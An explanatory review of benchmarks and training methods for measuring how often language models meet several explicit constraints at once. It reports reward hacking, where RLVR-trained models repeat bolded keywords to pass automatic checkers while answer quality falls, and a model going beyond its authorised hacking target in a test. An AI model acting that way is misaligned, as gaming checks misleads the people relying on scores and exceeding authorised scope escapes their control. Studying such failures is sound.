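# How well language models comply with several explicit constraints at once

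## How compliance with several constraints is measured

People often attach conditions to the requests they write for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They may specify a length, a format, or words that the answer must include or avoid. Each explicit requirement of this kind is called a constraint, or an instruction in some papers. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a fixed scoring method, to measure how often models meet several constraints at once.

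Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives a sample request for a short essay about renewable energy with four constraints. The essay must never use the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contain no word longer than eight characters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Suppose a model's essay meets every constraint except the limit on word length, because it contains "transport", which has nine letters. A scorer can give the essay three quarters of the credit for meeting three of the four constraints, or record a failure because it did not meet all four.

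Researchers measure compliance in two ways. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints that a model meets, and the all-constraints rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint in the request. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose two models each answer four requests with four constraints apiece, and each model misses four of the sixteen constraints. Both have a per-constraint rate of 75%. If the first model misses one constraint in every answer, its all-constraints rate is zero, while if the second misses all four in a single answer, its all-constraints rate is 75%.

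Which rate matters depends on how the answer is used. Vasileva treats the all-constraints rate as the relevant one for deployed systems. That seems right when another program reads the answer and rejects anything malformed. A failed constraint matters much less to a person who can fix it by hand, for example by deleting one long word. Neither rate measures how close a failed answer came to meeting a constraint. An answer of 48 words against a target of 50 is a failure under both, so Vasileva also reports a graded score that would give it about 0.96.

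### IFEval and the program check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which many later benchmarks extend. IFEval uses only verifiable constraints, meaning those that a short computer program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words" but not "write with a funny tone". The researchers chose this approach because they considered human grading slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and grading by a language model only as reliable as that model's judgement.

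IFEval, the best-known test in this area, has 25 types of verifiable constraint. They cover keywords, length, the language of the reply, letter case, punctuation, layout, and the words that open or close an answer. For example, a prompt may ask for exactly four bullet points or forbid commas. *M-IFEval* (2025), a multilingual extension, reports that 305 of IFEval's 541 prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, so more than half of the prompts don't test a combination of constraints.

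Attaching constraints at random can produce requests that make no sense. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a demand for five paragraphs alongside a limit of under 20 words. They built their prompts in four steps to avoid this:

1. They appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request.
2. They used a language model, prompted with a few examples, to identify illogical combinations, and removed those.
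3. They used the same technique to rephrase the surviving prompts, so that a model could not do well merely by recognising one form of words.
4. They read and edited the results one by one.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, still found six prompts with incompatible constraints, including one that tells the model to repeat the request word for word, commas included, and also to avoid commas. They also found errors in the checkers. One prompt requires the letter "o" at least six times, but its checker is set to accept only fewer than six. Another requires "#" signs, which the original checker could not count because it accepted only the letters a to z. A program check gives the same result every time, so it repeats such errors consistently. A few bad items in 541 hardly mattered when the best model failed a quarter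 of the prompts, but they matter more now that GPT-5 has scored 95.9%.

Trivial deviations can make an answer fail a check. If a prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the extra asterisks in the raw text make a simple comparison fail. IFEval's strict scoring checks the answer exactly as written, so it counts this as a failure. Its loose scoring runs the same check on eight versions of the answer: the original, plus every combination of three edits. The edits remove the asterisks used for bold and italics, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (often "Hope it helps."). If any version passes, the constraint counts as met.

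Loose scoring passes some compliant answers that strict scoring would fail, but it also passes some that do not comply. An answer slightly over a word limit can pass once its first line is removed. And because the rule treats each constraint separately, different versions of one answer can satisfy different constraints. A model could be scored as meeting both halves of the impossible comma prompt by repeating the request on the first line and writing everything after it without commas. Zhou and colleagues recommend loose scores only as a complement to strict ones.

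The first results date from the second half of 2023 and are no longer current. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts and met 83.6% of individual constraints. The figures for PaLM 2 S, the small version of Google's PaLM 2, were 43.1% and 55.8%. Loose scoring raised GPT-4's figures by about two points and PaLM 2 S's by between three and four. The two models differ so much in size that the gap between their scores is weak evidence about how their makers compare.

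These four numbers per model have since caused some confusion, because developers do not all quote the same one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the strict all-constraints rate, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) report the average of all four. For the same answers in the 2023 results, GPT-4 scores 76.9% on the strict all-constraints rate and 81.3% on the average, and PaLM 2 S scores 43.1% and 51.2%.

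### FollowBench and the LLM judge

Plenty of ordinary requirements, such as a tone or an intended audience, are beyond any short program. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, set out to include them. Their benchmark, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei, has 820 instructions in five categories:

- Content constraints narrow what the answer is about (five films, which must be Chinese, and released before 1990).
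- Situation constraints add circumstances, such as a small child at home when the user asks how to work productively there.
- Style constraints ask for a manner, such as Shakespeare's with a touch of humour.
- Format constraints govern layout and length.
- Example constraints put worked examples in the prompt, some of them in a misleading template that the model has to disregard.

A sixth set mixes categories. Situation and Example are constraints only in a loose sense, since a detail such as a child at home is background that a sensible answer takes into account, not a stated requirement on the text.

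The more useful innovation is that each item starts as a plain request and gains one constraint per level, up to five, so the underlying task stays mostly the same as constraints are added. IFEval lacks this design. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Instructions Multiply* that IFEval's prompts with three constraints also set different tasks from its prompts with one, so a lower score on them could come from the extra constraints or from the different tasks.

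FollowBench checks closed-ended items with programs and open-ended ones with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer meets a constraint. The judge was a GPT-4 version from November 2023. It sees the original request and every later version of it, identifies the constraint added at each step, and returns a yes or no for each. To test the judge, Jiang and colleagues had three experts label 100 cases and took the majority verdict on whether the answer met all its constraints. The judge agreed with that verdict 88% of the time. Agreement fell to 79% without the step-by-step history and to 67% with a standard prompt asking for a general quality score, which suggests that a judge that is decent at rating quality can be poor at checking compliance.

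Jiang and colleagues present the judge as having surpassed the experts, who agreed among themselves 85% of the time. That reading is generous, because the margin of error with 100 cases is around six points either way, and a majority vote is probably easier to agree with than any one expert. The judge, GPT-4, was also one of the 13 models under test, so it marked its own open-ended answers.

Later benchmarks have tended to divide the checking between programs and judges. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use programs to check one set of tasks and judges to assess another, and they recommend programs for any constraint on format. Changing the judge moved models' scores by 5 to 9 points but barely changed their ranking. Some benchmarks now test the judges themselves. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), for example, tests their verdicts on each constraint and allows "partial" as well as "yes"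 and "no".

FollowBench's two main measures are the two rates again, under new names. Take m instructions with n constraints each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to instruction i meets constraint j, and 0 if it does not. Then:

Hard satisfaction rate (HSR) = (1/m) · Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢₙ)

Soft satisfaction rate (SSR) = (1/mn) · Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₙ)

The product in the first formula is 1 only when every factor is 1, so a single miss wipes out the whole answer. In the second a miss costs one part in n. Other papers have coined further names for the same pair:

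| Work | Per-constraint rate | All-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | soft satisfaction rate (SSR) | hard satisfaction rate (HSR) |
| Harada and colleagues | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| Vasileva | marginal CSR (mCSR) | strict CSR (sCSR) |
| Xu and colleagues | constraint-level pass rate | task-level pass rate |

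GPT-4 did best of the 13 models on FollowBench, with these results by level:

| GPT-4, % | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-constraints rate | 84.7 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 61.9 |
| Per-constraint rate | 84.7 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 77.0 | 72.3 |

The all-constraints rate drops by 23 points between one constraint and five, and the per-constraint rate drops by 12. The small recovery at level 4 is probably not a real effect. Harada and colleagues, who looked specifically at the mixed set, attribute such reversals to the use of a judge and to small samples (that set has 17 instructions per level).

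Jiang and colleagues add a third measure, consistent satisfaction levels, which counts how many levels in a row a model passes from level 1 upwards and averages the count over all the ladders. GPT-4 averaged 3.3, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.9, and the weakest model averaged 1.4. Jiang and colleagues report an upper limit of about three constraints, but GPT-4's 3.3 is not the number of constraints it could handle, because the count stops at the first failure. A model that fails level 2 and then passes levels 3, 4 and 5 scores 1. Such recoveries were common. By the paper's own measure, GPT-4's failures at one level carried over to higher levels only 42.2% of the time.

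### The arithmetic of independent failures

The simplest explanation for why the all-constraints rate falls so much faster than the per-constraint rate is multiplication. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and failures are independent (missing one constraint makes missing another neither more nor less likely), then it meets all n constraints with probability pⁿ. At p = 95%, a model meets all of five constraints 77% of the time and all of ten 60% of the time. To meet all ten in 95% of answers, it would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

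The calculation assumes that failures on different constraints are independent, and the result depends heavily on this. If the same 5% of answers failed every constraint, the all-constraints rate would be 95% for any number of constraints. If no answer failed more than one constraint, the rate would be 75% with five constraints and 50% with ten. The calculation also assumes that the per-constraint rate, p, stays the same as constraints are added, but GPT-4's per-constraint rate on FollowBench changed.

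In the two 2023 benchmarks, failures on separate constraints looked nearly independent on IFEval but not on FollowBench. If failures were independent, GPT-4's per-constraint rate of 83.6% on IFEval, applied to the benchmark's mix of one, two and three constraints per prompt, would predict an all-constraints rate of 76.4%; the measured rate was 76.9%. For PaLM 2 S the prediction is 43.5% and the measurement 43.1%. On FollowBench, GPT-4's per-constraint rate of 72.3% at level 5 implies that it should have met all five constraints about 20% of the time, but it did so 61.9% of the time because its failures were heavily concentrated in the same answers. Part of the reason may be that most FollowBench prompt series add constraints of one kind on one subject, so an answer that misses one tends to miss several. Another part may be that some categories are harder than others. IFEval draws its constraints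 at random from unrelated types, but so few of its prompts have three constraints that it is a weak test of what happens at five or ten. Harada et al. and Vasileva have since tested the independence assumption at those higher counts, using program checks throughout, and Vasileva found failures to be nearly independent.

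## The case that models are improving quickly

Small gains in the per-constraint rate can greatly increase the share of answers that meet every constraint, because the rates multiply. With ten independent constraints, raising the per-constraint rate from 95% to 99% raises the all-constraints rate from 60% to 90%, which removes about three quarters of the failed answers. The optimistic case is that models have been making gains of this kind since 2023, and that developers now know how to train for them.

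### What developers report

OpenAI promotes its newest models partly on better compliance. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch post, OpenAI calls the model its best yet at keeping to an existing template. It says earlier models sometimes mistook a message in the middle of a task for a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, whereas GPT-6 Astra adopts the new requirement and keeps the earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company says the model's slides, spreadsheets and documents follow users' templates more closely than before.

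The September post has about 40 benchmark results, but none from a test of explicit constraints on an answer. It omits IFEval, probably because the newest models' scores on it are too close to tell them apart. The nearest results are from tests of related abilities. One tested whether models kept to a limit on their actions, rather than on the text of an answer. OpenAI gave them a difficult or impossible hacking task with an authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Another tested whether models could retrieve the right passage from between half a million and a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. This should help with long prompts, since a model has to find a constraint before it can meet it.

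IFEval gives the longest record of progress. GPT-4 failed 23% of its prompts in 2023, and GPT-5 failed 4%. By mid-2025, some small models with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored above 80%, as Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). That is roughly GPT-4's score from two years earlier, and a model of that size can run on a phone.

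### From 500 keywords to 5,000

IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints, so its scores don't measure how well a model handles thirty. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a benchmark from the company Distyl AI that tests models on 10 to 500 constraints, in steps of 10. The model has to write a business report, and each constraint is a single word that the report must include, such as "accountability".

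The researchers took the words from companies' annual filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and removed near-synonyms. They ran each of 20 models five times at each length, with a different selection of words each time, and a program searched the reports for exact matches. If a model merely listed the words, refused, or wrote something incoherent, they ran the prompt again. These are the results for six of the models:

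| Share of keywords included, % | 10 keywords | 100 keywords | 250 keywords | 500 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100.0 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three shapes of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stay close to perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then drop (threshold decay). GPT-4.1 declines at a roughly steady rate (linear decay). Llama 4 Scout and several other small or older models collapse within a few dozen keywords and then level off at around 7% to 15% (exponential decay).

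These are all per-constraint rates. At 250 keywords, o3's 97.8% means it left out an average of five or six keywords per report, so its reports would usually fail under the all-constraints rate, which requires every keyword.

Newer models generally did better. GPT-4.1 included three times as many of the 500 keywords as the older GPT-4o. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 52.7% with 500 keywords, ahead of its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.

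Models also met constraints near the top of the list more reliably. The researchers divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. This ratio was low for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords, and for most models settled between 1 and 1.5 beyond 300, when models were omitting keywords from every part of the list. GPT-4.1 mini's ratio was 3.4 at 100 keywords and 1.6 at 500. Putting the most important constraints first therefore seems to help most with medium-length lists.

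Within a year these scores were out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun from May 2026. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, first retested three of the original models with the original prompt and words. Its results were within 3 points of the 2025 figures for short lists and within about 10 points at 500 keywords. Then it tried newer models, and they included all 500. Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words before it saw much decline:

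- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. On longer lists it sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.

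Arize concludes that the best models have become "close to 10X better at following instructions in the last 12 months". The result at 500 keywords is the strongest evidence for this, because old and new models were tested on the same prompt and the same words. An average of 100% there also means an all-constraints rate of 100%, since no report can have missed a word.

The figures for longer lists are rougher. Arize made 92 calls to GPT-5.5, 120 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but these totals include trial runs and cover many list lengths. It gives the number of tries per length only for the older models. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, apparently because combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" set off a safety filter. Arize removed suspicious words from the vocabulary and still had to retry many times. On very long lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained,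 reasonably, that the report was impractical. Arize rightly counted this as a failure. It plans a formal paper with a fuller account of the method.

A 99% score, which GPT-5.5 reached, still means about 50 missing words on a list of 5,000. Arize also warns that the test measures only whether named items appear and is a proxy for other kinds of instruction. The test seems to overstate how well models follow those instructions, because the prompt supplies every word the model needs, and including one word rarely makes it harder to include another, unlike with the mixed constraints that Vasileva tested.

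Arize advises developers that they can now put long, detailed instructions in a single file and expect the model to follow them. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, however, encourages developers to revisit their standing instructions to avoid bloat. Eric Provencher, who works on developer experience at OpenAI, is quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) as saying that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped". Arize and OpenAI could both be right, since a model may be able to follow thousands of constraints and still do better work without most of them. Provencher's remark is also mild evidence that models comply, because guidance they ignored would presumably do little harm.

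### How training produces the gains

Verifiable constraints are unusually convenient to train on, because the program that marks a test can also mark practice answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this. Pyatkin and colleagues, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used the following procedure:

1. They attached up to six constraints to an ordinary request, avoiding pairs on a list of known conflicts.
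2. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt.
3. A program checked each constraint, and the answer's reward was the sum of the rewards for the constraints it met.
4. The training algorithm adjusted the model so that answers with above-average rewards for that prompt became more likely, and the others less likely.

A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight graphics processors, which is cheap by the standards of the field.

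The researchers applied this to Tülu 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They tested it on IFEval, whose 25 types of constraint were part of the training, and on IFBench, their new benchmark of 58 types that were not. The headline result is a rise from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. Those starting scores are for the finished Tülu 3, but the training began from an earlier version that scored 81.1% and 25.5%. The paper's tables also give a lower final IFBench score, 44.6%. By these figures, the training added about 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench.

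Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than stopping at three, even though IFEval's prompts have no more than three and IFBench's no more than two. In a separate comparison, the model reached 89.7% on IFEval with reinforcement learning, but 79.7% when the researchers used the same prompts and checkers to assemble pairs of compliant and non-compliant answers and trained it to prefer the compliant ones.

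Constraints that no program can check, such as tone, need a different source of reward. In AdvancedIF, a benchmark and training method from November 2025, Meta gives an LLM judge a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each conversation. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), experts wrote 1,645 conversations, which cover complex single requests, requirements that carry over several turns, and standing instructions in a system prompt. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. The best model, GPT-5 with reasoning, averaged 77.9%. Reinforcement learning raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

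Pyatkin and colleagues give partial credit, so their reward resembles the per-constraint rate. Meta rewards an answer only if it satisfies the whole rubric, which amounts to training directly on the all-constraints rate. Partial credit lets a weak model learn even when none of its answers are perfect, but it also rewards answers that a strict user would reject.

### Whether the gains carry over to new constraints

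Pyatkin and colleagues are sceptical of high IFEval scores. They argue that most models overfit to its 25 types of constraint, learning those types rather than the general skill. Developers often create training data for these types, and Nvidia reported building such data for Nemotron-4 340B from IFEval's own list of constraints. On IFBench's 300 prompts, leading models of early 2025 such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. IFBench's new constraints include writing two statements for every question and putting every nth word in French.

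The gap in scores between the two benchmarks probably overstates the overfitting, because the researchers also chose constraints for their difficulty. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, whether or not a model has practised either.

Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, the model was trained on the same types of constraint with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test had limits of 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as matching them, and often better. In the comparison of training methods, reinforcement learning's ten-point advantage on IFEval shrank to 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%). Still, the best version of Tülu gained 19 points on constraints it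 had never been trained on, so some of the skill was general.

IFBench scores from mid-2025 are a poor guide to models released since, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include neither IFBench nor IFEval. A high IFBench score today would be only partial evidence against overfitting, because the benchmark's constraints and checkers have been public since 2025 and developers can now train on them, as they did with IFEval's.

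Changing the wording of familiar prompts is another way to test for overfitting. Dong and colleagues, who found the faulty IFEval items, did this with IFEval++, a benchmark that presents each task in several close variants. The variants paraphrase the prompt, alter a constraint or add a distraction, and a model gets credit only if it passes them all. Kutomanov reports that scores fell by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by up to 61.8% for others. These are relative falls, so GPT-5's score of 95.9% would drop to about 78%.

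Part of that fall is expected, since a model has more chances to fail when it must pass every variant. If GPT-5 passed each variant 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass five in a row only 81% of the time. A user who phrases the same request in several ways should therefore expect an occasional failure, even from a model that scores near IFEval's maximum, but GPT-5's result doesn't show that it had memorised IFEval's wording. A fall of 61.8% is much harder to explain by the extra chances to fail alone.

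### When the constraint crowds out the task

A program that checks constraints doesn't measure the quality of the answer, and training against it can teach a model to neglect quality too. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears more than once, a rule that makes it hard to write a usable recipe. Many models prioritize the recipe and break the rule, while models trained with RLVR tend to follow the rule and write a worse recipe.

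In a more extreme case, the prompt combined a maths problem about a flower shop with constraints on keywords, length and highlighting. The trained model responded by repeating the required words in bold over and over. IFEval's checks could pass an answer like that, so scores may rise even as quality falls.

The researchers did find such a fall. The trained Tülu dropped from 33.5% to 21.3% on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. None of its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning changed by much more than two points. The training seems to have made the model worse at answering ordinary requests while leaving its knowledge largely intact.

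They then added a second reward for general quality, from a model trained to predict people's preferences. An answer that met a constraint earned an extra point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6% and the IFEval score held at 86.1%, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%. The change therefore lost about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. That training run lasted only 1,100 steps, which may account for some of the loss.

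Users of much larger models have similar complaints. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This complaint is about unstated wishes rather than explicit constraints, and the cause may have nothing to do with RLVR. But a model trained too hard against automatic graders would probably behave much the same way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the launch that the company still had work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

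## The case that failures compound as constraints accumulate

IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints, and IFScale uses hundreds of the same easy kind, so neither shows how models handle five or ten different requirements at once. Newer benchmarks do, and on all of them the share of answers that meet every constraint falls steeply as the number of constraints grows.

### One task, one to ten constraints

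Harada and colleagues built ManyIFEval to isolate the effect of the number of constraints. They took 216 tasks from IFEval and gave each one between one and ten constraints. They kept 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, leaving out those that conflict easily or that models rarely meet even when given alone. The remaining constraints are fairly ordinary, such as two bullet points, at least 400 words or no commas, and a program checks them all.

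| Model | All-constraints rate, 1 constraint | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | Per-constraint rate, 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 63% | 19% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 8% | 0% | 55% |

The first five models score within six points of each other with one constraint, but their scores range from 2% to 78% with ten. This spread is hard to predict from IFEval, on which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B all score between 84% and 86%.

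The decline is regular enough to predict. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model of the probability of success, using only the number of constraints as input. On tasks not used to fit it, its average error was four points with five constraints and two points with ten. A version fitted to prompts with up to nine constraints predicted the results for ten to within three points. A version fitted only to prompts with up to five was off by 15 points for ten, so tests with few constraints are a poor guide to performance with many.

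GPT-4o also judged the answers. With five constraints, it rated 81.5% of answers as meeting all of them, while the program check found 57.4%. With ten, the figures were 65.7% and 21.3%. The LLM judge's overestimate grew from 24 points to 44, presumably because longer lists produce more answers with a violation to overlook. GPT-4o is an old model, but the problem persists. In the tests for *MCJudgeBench*, newer judges with high overall accuracy were not equally good at spotting constraints that an answer had missed.

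A companion test, StyleMBPP, asks for short Python programs that follow up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. A likely cause is the rule that the file must include the MIT licence notice. The longest line of the usual text has 78 characters, and adding "# " to make it a Python comment brings it to 80. If that is the cause, one constraint is interfering with another, and a model could satisfy both by wrapping the line.

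### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, is much harder, with up to twelve constraints at once. Its 36 constraint types range from banned words to exact character counts and sentences whose lengths form a palindrome. A generator draws constraints at random and discards combinations that its rules identify as contradictory. At twelve constraints, it discards about 98% of combinations. Programs check the answers of 15 models.

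Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate with k constraints closely follows this formula:

Per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each extra constraint therefore lowers the rate for individual constraints to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of answers that meet every constraint falls much faster. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of individual constraints, but only 5.7% of answers met all eight. With twelve, the figures were 29.2% and 1.4%. The share of answers meeting every constraint first fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

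As constraints were added, success rates fell proportionally twice as fast for structural constraints, such as exact numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs, as for lexical ones, which require or forbid particular words and letters. Across the whole benchmark, models avoided a banned word 90% of the time but hit an exact word count at most 15% of the time. The constraints whose success rates fell fastest also tended to be those that models nearly met. For example, when every word had to be different, answers earned 78.6% on the graded score, but only 28.4% passed.

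These finer results depend on which constraints are in the pool. In Vasileva's earlier version, with 30 constraints and 14 models, compliance declined fastest for relational constraints (such as ordering items from a set of comparisons), at 2.4 times the lexical rate. Vasileva concludes in both versions that reliability breaks down beyond five or six constraints.

Vasileva then tried three ways of helping, each on three models:

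- Asking the model to plan before writing had no consistent effect, compared with a prompt that allowed as many tokens but did not ask for a plan.
- Asking it to check and revise its own answer raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude Opus 4.7.
- Taking the best of five attempts raised the rate by 22 to 24 points at most. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, the gain would have been over 50.

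The models kept failing the same prompts, even though their attempts almost always differed in wording. Self-correction and retries let a model handle one or two more constraints before the rate at which it met all of them fell below 50%. A developer whose program can check the answer may find that gain worth paying for, though the fifth attempt will usually add much less than the second.

### Constraints spread over a conversation

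People often add requirements during a conversation. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues spread one to three format constraints from IFBench across a conversation with 4 to 10 user turns, and the model's final reply has to meet them all. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it at least once in eight tries, so the failures can't be due to impossible requests.

On average, 14 models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, fell from 59.3% to 31.6%. The average pass rate per constraint stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, with no steady decline. An extra constraint therefore did not seem to make the others harder, unlike in Vasileva's tests, although three constraints may be too few to show this effect.

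A second set of tasks uses requirements closer to everyday ones, such as keeping up a persona. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but they met every requirement in 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements and in 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. Three LLM judges scored most of this set. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient and GPT-5.5 the strictest. Any two judges agreed on at least 94% of requirements, but each judge passed about 90%, so they would agree on most by chance.

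Reasoning helped a good deal on the format constraints. Letting Qwen3.5 27B think before answering raised its all-constraints rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, and GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. Harada and colleagues found the same on ManyIFEval, where o3-mini met all ten constraints 53% of the time at low effort and 78% at high. These gains conflict less than they appear to with Vasileva's result on planning, because Vasileva gave both sides of the comparison the same number of tokens, whereas Qwen used about 700 tokens per answer without thinking and over 5,000 with it. The extra tokens probably matter more than an instruction to plan.

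Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 turns, and models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those given just before the final reply. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which used constraints taken from real conversations, found a decline over 50 turns. Across 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last with one constraint, 38% with three given at the start, and 63% with three given one at a time. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its initial level, then declined again, often faster.

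The two studies differ most obviously in length, but that may not be the main difference, since accuracy in SEQUOR also slipped within the five or ten turns after a replacement. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies in advance, whereas each model in SEQUOR continued from its own replies, so a model that broke a constraint once then had an example of the violation in its context. Some models also ran out of space for the whole conversation, and the researchers dropped the oldest turns, which could include the constraint itself. This can't fully explain the decline, because accuracy fell by 27% even when every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

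Restating the constraints may be a simple remedy. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with conversations of up to 20 turns, in which repeating all the constraints at the end of the input raised the per-constraint rate by 22.3 points.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva attributes the collapse to nearly independent failures whose probabilities multiply, but the headline figures don't fit simple multiplication. If models met each of eight constraints 40.7% of the time, independently, they would meet all eight in under 0.1% of answers, but the measured rate was 5.7%.

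Averaging over unequal models can produce a gap like this. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%, and failures are independent within each model. Squaring their average of 50% gives a predicted rate of 25% for meeting two constraints together. The true average is 41%, because the strong model meets both 81% of the time and the weak one 1%. The same thing happens within a single model if all the constraints are easy to meet in some prompts and hard to meet in others.

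Both effects seem to contribute. In prompts with eight constraints, the share of constraints met ranged from 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.2% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives about 1.5%, roughly twenty times the naive prediction, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that. The remaining gap has to come from differences between prompts. In prompts with six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them. Raising that rate to the sixth power gives 40%, but the model met all six constraints in at least 50% of prompts.

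Xu and colleagues tested each model separately, which removes the first effect. Every model still scored above the simple product, by an average of 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. They attribute this to some tasks being hard in every respect, and found that all 14 models failed 36% of the tasks analysed. GPT-4's results on FollowBench are more extreme, as it met all five constraints three times as often as independence predicts.

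Vasileva measured directly whether constraints fail together by calculating a correlation for each pair, within each model and for each number of constraints. The correlation would be 0 if the two constraints failed independently and 1 if they always failed together. The average was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text, such as an exact number of sentences and an acrostic spelled out by the first letters of sentences. So most pairs are close to independent, but small correlations add up in a prompt with eight constraints, which has 28 pairs.

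Vasileva also reports that models do better than the independence prediction at every number of constraints up to eleven. Part of that excess must be an artefact, because it is largest, at 26 points, with a single constraint, where there is nothing to combine. The prediction apparently uses each constraint's average compliance rate over all prompts, which is well below the rate when that constraint appears alone.

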